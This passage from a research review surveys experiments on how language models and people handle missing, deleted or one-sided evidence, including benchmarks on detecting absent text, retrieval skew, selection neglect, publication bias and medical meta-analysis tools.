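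Telling a model to be fair is the easiest option, but it works poorly. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an instruction not to favor any news source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. In Song and colleagues' shopping test, telling models that a website's address had no bearing on price changed their choices by about one percentage point at most. Telling them that the less favored shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. But this replaces one assumption with another, and the person writing the instruction must already know which source the model favors. Huang and colleagues' step-by-step guidance gave the most consistent improvement, though all their prompts for reducing bias made summaries mention fewer of the people, places and organizations in the articles. For the strike, the equivalent would be to ask for each group's explanation separately.

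Separating the reading from the counting looks more promising. In a first pass, the model reads each letter under a neutral number and records which cause the writer blames. Code then matches the numbers to the writers' positions and tabulates how many writers in each group blamed each cause. In a second pass, the model writes the summary from the table and the labeled letters, and code checks the summary's counts against the table. The neutral numbers follow the advice of *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), which found that file names alone biased models' scores for texts and recommends scrambling such information before analysis. In Song and colleagues' searches, hiding the sources narrowed the gap between favored and avoided websites by about 12 percentage points.

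But the first pass may misread letters whose meaning depends on the writer, and a phrase such as "the men under me" reveals the writer anyway. Invented group names could help where the task depends on which letters belong together. Before any special training, Song and colleagues' models chose each of the unfamiliar, made-up shop names about equally often. None of these studies tested the full two-pass procedure on an archive.

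An auditor can also measure the effect of labels by rerunning the summary with the labels swapped. Any systematic change beyond the normal variation between runs comes from the labels. This works only for letters that could plausibly come from either group, since a letter about "the men under me" makes no sense with a worker's label.

*Same Text, Different Filename* also suggests averaging the results of several models. That would reduce errors that differ from model to model, but not preferences that models share. Song and colleagues examined 12 common websites most closely and found only two that some models favored and others avoided.

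Developers could try to remove the preference itself. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices in which Amazon offered the better product half the time. When the products were equally good, the models chose Amazon 54% to 63% of the time before this training and 50% to 52% afterwards. The same method created a bias when one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples. To balance "manager" and "worker" in this way, a developer would need examples in which neither label predicts the better evidence, but for many historical questions one of them does.

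## Experiments with missing and one-sided documents

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model summarizes a lopsided archive and explains, unprompted, how the missing documents may affect the conclusion. Researchers have tested parts of this task separately, by checking whether models can identify deleted text, how far one-sided documents sway their answers, and whether they report that evidence is mixed or weak.

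### Finding deleted text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The F1 score combines the share of deleted lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were actually missing. If a poem has lost 20 of its 200 lines and a model lists 25 lines, 15 of them correctly, it has found 75% of the missing lines and 60% of its list is correct, which gives an F1 score of 67%. A model that copied out the whole poem would list every missing line but score only 18%.

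A short program could do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. But when the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism these models use to find relevant text. At each step, the model compares a query with a key for every position in its input. An inserted line has keys that a query can match, but a deleted line leaves nothing to match at the place where it used to be. To test this idea, the researchers put the words "missing line" at each gap in the edited copy. Average scores rose sharply:

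| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The improvement is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look, which would help a human reader too. Fu and colleagues call it "initial evidence". Extra reasoning helped less, even though it added thousands of words. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without markers only to 69.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.6% to 71.2%.

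Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models, which may do much better, especially if they can run code. But even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can report skew, because AbsenceBench gives the model the complete document for comparison. This is like giving the historian all 400 letters to the mediator and asking which 300 are missing from the folder. Fu and colleagues warn that a model could solve the benchmark and still miss subtler absences, such as missing evidence.

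The markers suggest that an archivist with the mediator's register could try adding an entry for each lost letter, such as "Letter 214, from a worker, lost", so that the model has some text to read for each gap. This works only for gaps that someone has already found. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes the same point about models that check clinical notes for errors. In that study, a panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. An automated search for better instructions produced a list of things to look for, so that a model could look for omissions by checking whether each item was present. An archive could use an outside list, such as the register, in the same way.

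An older experiment, *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), tested a missing topic instead of missing lines. It asked five models to summarize what a set of news articles or conversations said about a subtopic that none of the documents discussed, with instructions to answer "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most reliable, answering correctly for 71% of the news sets. Models generally did worse as the number of documents grew. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the mistake matters because the invented text hides a gap in the collection. A historian who asked such a model what the factory's apprentices thought of the strike might get a confident paragraph even if no letter mentioned them.

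### Following a one-sided mix

When models don't notice a gap, their answers tend to follow the documents they have. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Factual Yet One-Sided* with 210 contested questions on 42 topics. They started with a collection of documents and added accurate ones that all took the same side. Two reviewers checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after settling disagreements, judged every one they checked to be supported by its sources. When they added the most, the new documents made up an average of 18.9% of those on each topic, about the same as adding seven documents to 30.

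A RAG system then passed five documents to a model, which answered in three to five sentences. A second model scored each answer as 1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. With extra supporting documents, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.373, so supportive answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 per 100 answers. With extra opposing documents, it averaged −0.325. When the added documents made up only 6.4%, the averages were +0.115 and −0.129.

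Four models from other companies also moved toward whichever side had gained documents. Their averages ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with extra supporting documents and from −0.095 to −0.424 with extra opposing ones. Google's Gemma 4 had the weakest result, −0.095, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

The search step increased the imbalance. Of the five documents that Claude Opus 4.8 received, an average of 1.7 had been added when the additions were supportive and 1.4 when they were opposing. Added documents made up about 35% and 28% of what the model read, respectively, compared with 18.9% of the documents on the topic. An auditor who counted only the documents in the collection would have underestimated the skew in what the model read.

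Yang and colleagues tried to correct the skew by changing which five documents the model received. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a group is short, it looks further down the results, as far as number 50. If there still aren't enough, it fills the empty places with the next documents in the ranking, whatever side they take. The researchers also wrote an instruction warning the model that its documents might be unbalanced and asking it to weigh the best evidence on both sides equally. They tested each measure alone and then both together:

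| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Extra supporting documents | Extra opposing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five and the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced five | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced five and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction did less on its own because it changed only how the model treated the five documents. If all five support a proposal, a model can soften its wording or say that others disagree, but it has no opposing document to report or cite. Balancing also works only if the collection contains opposing documents. It could supply the ten surviving letters from workers, but not the 270 that are lost.

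Balancing also assumes a standard, as the newspaper comparison did. Yang and colleagues count a score of zero as success. That suits a question on which both sides have good arguments, but it doesn't suit a historian's question about how opinion was divided. If a model received two letters from each side in the supportive town, it couldn't infer from them that most writers wanted the bridge. A balanced answer could also hide the skew from the reader. The classifier's labels for the top 20 results would be useful in a coverage statement because they show the mix before the system changed it.

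The experiment doesn't show whether the models would have disclosed the imbalance. All the prompts told them to use only the retrieved documents, and not to refuse or ask for more information just because the evidence was limited.

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how far evidence moves a model's stated opinion, using human-written arguments from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They asked nine models neutrally worded questions on up to 107 issues. The models had to choose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mix, or equal numbers for each side. Asked whether historic statues should come down, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split when it had no arguments. It favored removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against it.

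But the models' opinions poorly reflected the proportions in their evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku favored removal in 93.3% of answers when the arguments were three to one in favor, but opposed it in only 59.4% when they were three to one against. On the Affordable Care Act, Llama 3.1 405B took the critical side every time when it read only critical arguments, but just 6.7% of the time when the researchers included a single favorable one. Some one-sided arguments had no effect, and a few moved models slightly in the opposite direction. Prior opinion accounts for part of this. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before reading anything.

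If summaries behave the same way, a reader can't infer the mix of documents from a model's conclusion. One vivid letter from a worker might affect the conclusion far more than its share of the folder would suggest, or hardly at all. This is another reason to count the letters with ordinary code and print the counts.

When Claude Opus 4 had nothing to read, it declined to take a side on gun control, for example, in 83.3% of its answers. It stopped refusing when it was given arguments, whether one-sided or balanced. These were refusals to give an opinion on political questions, so they don't measure caution about evidence. But the result suggests that supplying documents can remove a model's reluctance to answer without giving it a better reason to answer.

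### Recognizing a problem and reporting it

A model may recognize a weakness in its evidence and still leave it out of the answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied models that check claims against evidence and return a verdict of supported, refuted, conflicting or insufficient. "Conflicting" applies when the evidence materially supports both sides, including when a claim rests on selected facts. Xu gave the models 150 claims that an existing dataset placed in this category, along with the dataset's evidence for both sides. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence included a general refutation and a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

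That panel wrongly chose a side on 18.7% of the 150 claims. Four newer models, tested one at a time, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. In the instructions for these tests, Xu described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told the models not to reduce a conflict to one side, and gave three worked examples. When Xu only named the four verdicts in the instructions, the newer models chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

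Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them gave answers reliable enough to analyze. These two recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side. They reported a conflict less than 12% of the time when they had been right to choose a side, so the question didn't simply lead them to report a conflict every time.

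Xu turned off or minimized the newer models' reasoning, which may have made the errors more common, and nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels. The experiment also differs from an archive with missing letters, because both sides were present, so searching for more evidence would not have fixed these errors. Still, the models often didn't use a verdict meant for this exact situation, which is a warning for anyone who plans to add a "source coverage" field to a summary and assume that the model will fill it in properly.

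In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) found that the purpose of a request can have an even larger effect. Okumura wrote six business cases in which AI use was correlated with better results, but the evidence didn't show that AI had caused them. In one, companies that adopted AI had 15% lower labor costs on average. The main flaw was selection, since the adopters may have differed from the rest in size and industry. Four models answered questions about each case, ten times in each of two versions.

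In one version, the models were asked for an academic examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". Between 91.7% and 100% of each model's answers identified a specific problem, such as selection bias or the lack of a comparison group. In the other version, the models were given the same data and asked for management advice, and only 6.7% to 18.3% of the answers identified a problem. On the labor-cost case, none of the 40 answers did.

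Nearly all the remaining caution came from one case, in which the user asked how to judge whether to introduce AI. Of the 40 answers to that question, 34 identified a problem. In the other five cases, which asked for a recommendation or help in explaining one, only one of 200 answers did. Okumura noticed this pattern only after collecting the answers, and a single case can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject. If the pattern holds for archives, a historian who asks for "a briefing on how agitators caused the strike" will hear less about missing letters than one who asks what the letters can establish.

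Okumura then ran the advice version again and followed each answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Most of the second answers identified a problem, even though the sentence didn't name one.

Similar but indirect evidence comes from programming. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, gave 15 models 1,800 coding problems with flawed descriptions, such as ones with a misleading hint or a missing condition. The average detection rate was 28% when the models were told only to write the code and 65% when they were also told to check the description for errors. A faulty coding problem differs from a skewed archive, and the clues to the fault are usually in the text, so the result only indicates how much a direct request can change.

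| Model | Task | Identified a problem unprompted | Identified a problem when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | Business advice | 13% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Business advice | 17% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Business advice | 18% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Business advice | 7% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Faulty coding problem | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | Faulty coding problem | 23% | 81% |
| o4-mini | Faulty coding problem | 12% | 71% |

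The scores in the right-hand column may overstate the models' performance. All of Okumura's cases had weak evidence and all of Li and colleagues' prompted problems had faults, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. This matters because in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, the instruction that helped the model catch false assumptions also made it challenge many sound questions. Of the three experiments on reporting a problem, only Xu's follow-up question included a comparable check for false objections. Okumura's grading also relied on Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, although Okumura's own blind grades for 50 answers matched the model's grades 90% of the time.

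The left-hand column matters more to a reader who doesn't suspect a problem. A short request was often enough to get the models to identify the problem, so the low figures in that column don't mean they were incapable of it. A developer could therefore add a separate step that asks about source coverage before the model writes its summary. The developer would also need to test that step on complete and balanced collections, to check that it doesn't just produce boilerplate caveats.

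### How people reason about hidden evidence

People make a similar mistake, and experiments on them have reproduced the problem of a skewed archive more closely. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had participants estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each person saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side as the guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

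In one round, a person who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was 50, 70 or 90, with an expected value of 70. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

The participants' average answer was 119, about halfway between 110 and 130. In a comparison group, the computer showed 70 in place of each hidden number, and the average answer was 110. So people could do the arithmetic once the hidden numbers were on the screen.

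Individuals differed widely around the halfway figure. In three versions of the experiment, 60% of participants were best described as either correcting fully or not correcting at all and averaging the numbers they saw. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half, which suggests that many people hadn't thought of them. When Enke made the visible numbers harder to average but left the hidden ones just as easy to infer, participants neglected the hidden ones more.

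Selection neglect disappeared once people knew the selection rule in an experiment reported in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022). Each participant had a virtual urn that was equally likely to contain 10%, 40% or 60% red balls. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, replacing each one before the next draw. It showed every red ball but, on average, only one in ten of the blue balls. A participant whose urn was 40% red would see about 20 red balls and three blue ones over the ten rounds, making 87% of the visible balls red.

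The researchers gave three groups of 62 students different amounts of information. Anyone who took the visible balls at face value would choose 60% red more often than the correct frequency of about a third.

| What participants knew | Guesses of 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact selection rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

A general warning that some draws were hidden made almost no difference. It didn't make people less confident either, and confidence rose over the rounds in all three groups. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to take the sample at face value when they didn't know the rule, because they applied that simple method more consistently.

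The results of the two experiments differ on whether knowing the rule is enough, since Enke's participants knew it and many still ignored the hidden numbers. A likely reason is that Enke's task was harder. His participants had to average several numbers, usually for two problems at once, while participants in the urn experiment had to choose among three percentages. López-Pérez and colleagues expected their own result to depend on the problem being simple.

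The urn experiment is direct evidence that the wording of coverage statements matters. "Some draws are hidden" resembles a boilerplate caveat, and people who read it guessed about as badly as those who read nothing. The exact rule resembles a sentence such as "the company kept copies of most managers' letters, but few workers kept theirs". Enke's results suggest also doing the calculation for the reader, as in the earlier statement that gave the 27% alongside the 81%. Both experiments used numbers and colored balls, and most participants were students, so readers of historical summaries may respond differently.

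### The same experiment with language models

The urn experiment would be easy to adapt for language models, but nobody appears to have published such a test. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models, like people, neglect how their samples arose. Its evidence is mostly analogies and hypothetical cases, such as an upcoming election with twice as much opinion available about the governing party as about its opponent.

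The bridge letters could supply the missing test. A model would receive the same 90 supporting and ten opposing letters each time, along with the fact that 1,000 people had written. Only the note about how the letters survived would change:

| Note given with the letters | What a good summary would say about all 1,000 writers |
|---|---|
| None | The letters do not show how opinion was divided |
| "The clerk did not keep every letter" | The letters do not show how opinion was divided |
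| The clerk kept 18% of supporting letters and 2% of opposing ones | About 50% supported the bridge |
| The clerk kept every tenth letter without opening any | About 90% supported the bridge |

The experimenter would ask for a summary in every run, and in half of them would also ask whether the letters were representative. Comparing the two halves would show how much the model's reporting of skew depends on the reader suspecting it and asking. The last note is the control, because a warning of skew there would be a false alarm.

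Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a summary written without a note will lean toward the 90 supporters, and Okumura's suggest that models will mention the clerk's choices more often when asked. The reader needs a model to connect the third note to its main finding and correct the figure without being asked, but the existing experiments are less useful for predicting how often that will happen. Even if models succeed, a harder problem will remain untested, because the third note gives the selection rule explicitly, while real catalogues often contain only hints that a collection is partial.

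## Medical evidence and unpublished results

In medicine, readers can often find out which documents are missing. Researchers are more likely to publish a study if its results are favorable, a pattern called publication bias. But many countries legally require them to register clinical trials, as Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) note in *RegCheck*. They are supposed to register a trial before they know its result, so a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov can include trials whose results were never published.

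*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites two studies, neither from medicine, that suggest how heavily results can be filtered before publication. The first found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of government-funded experiments. The second found positive results in 96% of ordinary psychology papers, but in only 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

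Suppose researchers run 20 trials of a drug and ten succeed, meaning that patients did clearly better with the drug than without it. The researchers publish nine of the successes and three of the failures. A model that summarizes the 12 papers can correctly write that 75% of the published trials succeeded. The success rate across all 20 trials is 50%.

The registry shows that eight trials are missing, but not how they turned out. The worst-case bound described earlier puts the number of successful trials between 9 and 17 of the 20, or 45% to 85%. If we assume that the missing trials resembled the published ones, as in the estimate for the strike letters, the figure stays at 75%. Publication bias makes the lower part of the range more likely, but it isn't enough to infer a rate of 50%.

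### Searching the registries

Medical reviewers look for unpublished results when they carry out a systematic review, which is an attempt to find every study that meets a set of criteria. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results into a weighted average. To look for missing trials, a reviewer can search a registry for all trials of a drug, look for a paper on each one and ask the investigators for any unpublished results.

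This works only if the registry is reasonably complete. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011) point out in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* that registries can reveal unpublished trials without providing their results. If every registered trial has a paper that reports the relevant outcome, limiting the analysis to registered trials should rule out publication bias.

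A published trial can also have missing results. In *ROB-ME*, Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023) imagine a trial in which injections for shoulder pain improve strength but not pain. The investigators might publish only the result for strength. A reader can detect the omission by comparing the paper with the outcomes listed in the registry. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes several other discrepancies, such as a paper that reports an outcome at one hour when the investigators had planned to measure it at 24 hours. But in a survey cited by Cummins and colleagues, only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

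### Funnel plots and their other explanations

Reviewers also look for signs of missing trials in the published results. A funnel plot has one point per trial, with the estimated effect on the horizontal axis and the standard error, a measure of imprecision, on the vertical axis. Large, precise trials appear at the top, and small trials scatter more widely at the bottom. A complete set should therefore look like a symmetrical upside-down funnel.

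Publication bias can remove one side of a funnel plot. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and researchers publish only statistically significant benefits, which must be at least 1.96 times the standard error. A large trial with a standard error of 0.5 needs a drop of about 1 point, so it will nearly always be published. A small trial with a standard error of 3 needs a drop of about 6 points, so it will be published only if it overstates the effect at least about threefold.

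Egger's test checks for this pattern by fitting a line to the points,

effect = *a* + *b* × standard error,

with more weight on the precise trials. If *b* is further from zero than chance would easily explain, the plot is asymmetric. Trim-and-fill goes on to estimate a correction. It sets aside the most extreme small trials on the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical, and uses the rest to locate the center. It then restores the trials it set aside and adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the other side. The new average is a correction only if unpublished trials caused the gap and had roughly those mirrored results.

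Sterne and colleagues warn that asymmetry often has other causes. Small early trials may enroll patients at higher risk, who benefit more, or deliver a treatment more thoroughly than large trials can. They also tend to have weaker methods, which can exaggerate effects. For some measures, such as odds ratios, the estimate and its standard error are mathematically linked, so a plot can be asymmetric even if no results are missing. Chance can also produce asymmetry.

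Their main example is magnesium as a treatment for heart attacks. Small trials suggested that it saved lives, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit. The funnel plot was asymmetric, but many of the favorable small trials had results that weren't statistically significant, so a preference for publishing significant results couldn't fully explain the asymmetry. Flaws in the small trials or improvements in standard care were other plausible explanations. The combined result also depended on how the trials were averaged. Weighting them by precision gave ISIS-4 90% of the weight and showed no benefit, while weighting them more equally made magnesium look effective.

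A symmetrical plot doesn't rule out publication bias either, since the tests often miss it. Sterne and colleagues advise against using the tests with fewer than ten studies, so the 12 published drug trials would barely qualify. The methods can also disagree. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Egger's test found significant asymmetry (*p* = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies. The researchers concluded that the risk of publication bias was low and attributed the asymmetry to the small number of studies and their widely varying results. A model that ran both tests but reported only one could have led readers to suspect publication bias or to see no sign of it, depending on which test it reported.

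### ROB-ME and PRISMA

ROB-ME, short for "Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence", is a tool for judging how much missing evidence matters to a particular meta-analysis. It has four steps:

1. Choose the meta-analyses to assess and define which studies and results belong in each.
2. Find eligible studies whose results are missing, using registry entries, study plans, papers and any information from the investigators. Record in a table which results are available, and consider why the others are not.
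3. Consider whether there may be further studies that the search didn't find.
4. Answer eight questions about each meta-analysis and judge its risk of bias as "low", "high" or "some concerns".

Four of the eight questions concern "known unknowns", such as the eight trials in the registry. Reviewers ask whether investigators withheld results because of what those results showed, and whether including them would noticeably change the average. The other four concern "unknown unknowns", which reviewers can assess by using funnel plots and checking whether the result holds under different assumptions about what is missing. Page and colleagues expect assessing the known gaps to take the most work but also to be the most informative, because reviewers can more easily calculate the possible effect of those gaps.

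ROB-ME depends on people judging motives they can't observe. An investigator may not have reported an outcome because it was unfavorable, because too many patients dropped out, or because nobody measured it. Page and colleagues recommend that at least two people make the assessment independently, and they provide clues to help. For instance, a trial that reports deaths from one cause must have recorded deaths from all causes, so a missing total is suspicious.

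PRISMA 2020, a checklist for reporting systematic reviews, includes items on how authors assessed the risk from missing results and what they found for each synthesis. It relies on authors having done this work and can't improve a poor search, but it gives readers something specific to check. For example, *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies, reports searching preprints and conference papers and comparing studies with their registered plans where possible. It also explains that nine studies with such different outcome measures were too few for a funnel plot.

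For the 12 published drug trials, a model could write:

> This summary draws on 12 published trials, nine of which found a clear benefit. The registry lists eight more completed trials with no published results. Depending on those results, between 45% and 85% of all 20 trials found a benefit. Researchers are less likely to publish trials that find no benefit, so the true share is probably below the 75% in the published papers.

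### Models given the reviewers' studies

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models draw the same conclusions as expert reviewers from the same studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organization that reviews health research. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. Models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

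The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. The models did best when a treatment clearly raised or lowered an outcome, and worst when the reviewers considered the effect uncertain. Even the better models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". The two answers mean different things to a patient, because "no difference" is a finding about the treatments, while "uncertain effect" means that the studies can't settle the question.

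All 24 models made a mistake of this kind on a question about COVID-19 in schools. The one relevant study compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect on infections uncertain because the estimate was imprecise and many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem, although it had the full article.

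Accuracy was also lower when the reviewers had less confidence in the evidence. Instructions to grade each study's design didn't remove this pattern, and they reduced DeepSeek V3's overall performance by nearly 20%. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study individually supported the reviewers' answer, compared with 41% when none did. However, Polzak and colleagues used the same model to decide which studies supported the answer, so part of that gap comes from how they measured support.

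The tested models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. MedEvidence also includes only studies that the reviewers had found, so it can't test whether a model would detect unpublished trials. But the missing staff results were described in the study itself, and a model that overlooks those seems unlikely to mention missing trials unprompted.

To raise the possibility of unpublished results, a model would have to use its general knowledge of publication bias to question the papers in front of it. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found that giving models documents can keep them from using such outside knowledge. They took 203 MedEvidence questions and replaced the real treatments in the questions and studies with invented words, unrelated medicines, everyday objects or poisons. The nine models tested sometimes doubted the absurd treatments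 when they saw only the questions, but mostly accepted them when they also saw the studies. Even when a prompt encouraged skepticism, replacing the treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points. Some models may have treated the task as a reading exercise, so the result doesn't show that they would recommend a poison to a patient, but it does suggest that models don't always use the outside knowledge they have.

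### When more papers make the answer worse

A model might seem safer if it read more papers, but Sun and Guo (2026), in *When More Evidence Hurts*, argue that this can increase the error. Their theorem concerns a treatment with no effect and a system that counts votes. Each paper it retrieves is positive with probability ½ + *b*, where *b* is greater than zero, and the system answers "beneficial" if more than half the papers are positive. After *t* papers, the probability of this wrong answer is approximately

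Φ(*b*√*t* / *σ*), where *σ*² = (½ + *b*)(½ − *b*)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. As *t* grows, the result approaches 1. If 60% of papers are positive, *b* is 0.1 and the system is wrong about 82% of the time after 20 papers and 98% after 100. This is Meng's big data paradox in another form.

The theorem requires most papers to be positive even when a treatment is useless, and publication bias alone may not produce that majority. By chance, about 2.5% of trials of a useless drug will show a statistically significant benefit. If researchers publish 90% of those and 30% of the rest, as in the earlier example, only about 7% of the published trials will be positive. A system that counts votes will correctly answer "no effect", and more papers will make it more reliable. Positive trials would have to be more than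 39 times as likely to be published as the rest to form a majority. Switching outcomes, or leaving disappointing results out of abstracts, could also increase the share of papers that appear positive.

Sun and Guo then tested a search agent on 140 questions based on Cochrane reviews, half about beneficial treatments and half about treatments with no effect. At each step, the agent retrieved abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and added the claims it extracted to a network of causes and effects. The researchers counted a question as "drift" if the agent had the right answer at some point but the wrong one when it stopped.

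| System | Drift | Correct on "no effect" | Correct on "beneficial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, up to 3 steps | 7.9% | 47.1% | 81.4% |
| Agent, up to 5 steps | 11.4% | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| Agent, up to 10 steps | 14.3% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| Agent, up to 20 steps | 15.7% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| Agent with stopping rule | 6.4% | 61.4% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet, no search | – | 42.9% | 91.4% |
| Claude Sonnet, 10 abstracts | – | 31.4% | 95.7% |

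Drift doubled between 3 steps and 20. Part of that increase is expected, because a longer search gives the agent more chances to reach the right answer and then change it. Accuracy on treatments with no effect is a better measure. It fell from 47.1% to 40.0%, or five questions out of 70, though not steadily. The comparison between treatments with no effect and beneficial ones is more persuasive. Among questions the agent had answered correctly at some point, it had lost the right answer by step 20 for 46.9% of the treatments with no effect and 10.0% of the beneficial ones.

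The stopping rule has two main parts. The agent stops if a step hardly changes its probabilities for the possible answers, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence introduced earlier. It also stops if a separate model, trained on earlier searches, scores the evidence as less similar than before to the evidence behind correct answers. The rule raised accuracy on treatments with no effect to 61.4%, after an average of 3.7 steps.

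A fixed limit of three or five steps did much worse than the rule, so reading fewer papers can't be the whole reason for the improvement. The rule's overall accuracy was 69.3%, close to the 67.1% that Claude Sonnet achieved without searching. Sun and Guo also acknowledge that an agent's probabilities can settle on a wrong answer. Stopping early may limit the damage from a skewed literature, but it doesn't find the missing trials or tell the reader about them. Searching the registry would add evidence that hadn't gone through the same selection.

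### Comparing papers with registries

No published test appears to have asked a language model to apply ROB-ME. The closest work uses tools that assess one trial at a time. *ROBoto2* (2025) tests models on RoB 2, a standard set of questions about bias in a randomized trial. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) also covers bias in choosing which result to report, such as when investigators measure pain in two ways and publish only the better score. A model could answer such questions correctly for all 12 published drug trials without discovering the eight unpublished ones.

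Some systems compare papers with registry entries. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), small open models judged whether a planned outcome and a reported outcome were the same. The best model had an F1 score of 0.75, and a majority vote of three models reached 0.78. The outcomes had already been extracted for the models, so a full check would also need software to find the outcomes in the documents and decide whether each discrepancy mattered.

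RegCheck compares a study's registration with its paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or primary outcome. Search software finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model judges whether they agree. The report quotes the passages word for word so that the user can check the judgment. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating RegCheck's accuracy.

Both systems start with a paper, so they can find an outcome that the paper omits but not a trial that was never published. To find the eight unpublished trials, a system would have to start with the registry, list every trial of the drug and search for a paper on each. Agents already automate some other checks. For example, *meta-pipe* (2026) draws funnel plots, runs Egger's test and trim-and-fill, and warns the user when there are fewer than ten studies.

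### Have models learned publication bias?

What a model learns in training may also be skewed. Lee argues that models trained on a literature full of successes will learn a distorted estimate of how often experiments work. The evidence Lee cites shows that the literature is skewed, but the effect on models is still a hypothesis, and Lee proposes two experiments but ran none.

The first experiment would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, such as the drug, the disease and the design, and have them estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chances of trials that failed. The test would work best with trials that ended after the models were trained, since the results might otherwise be in their training data. The second experiment would add records of related trials to the prompt. Lee predicts that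 adding only successful trials would make the forecasts worse, and that including failed trials too would improve them, especially with an explanation of why each one failed.

Sun and Guo's results for Claude Sonnet fit the first prediction. Without searching, the model correctly judged 91.4% of the beneficial treatments but only 42.9% of those with no effect. That pattern could come from publication bias in its training data or from a general tendency to answer yes. If Lee is right, a model's training would be a poor check on the 12 published drug trials.

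### What PRISMA-LLM would disclose

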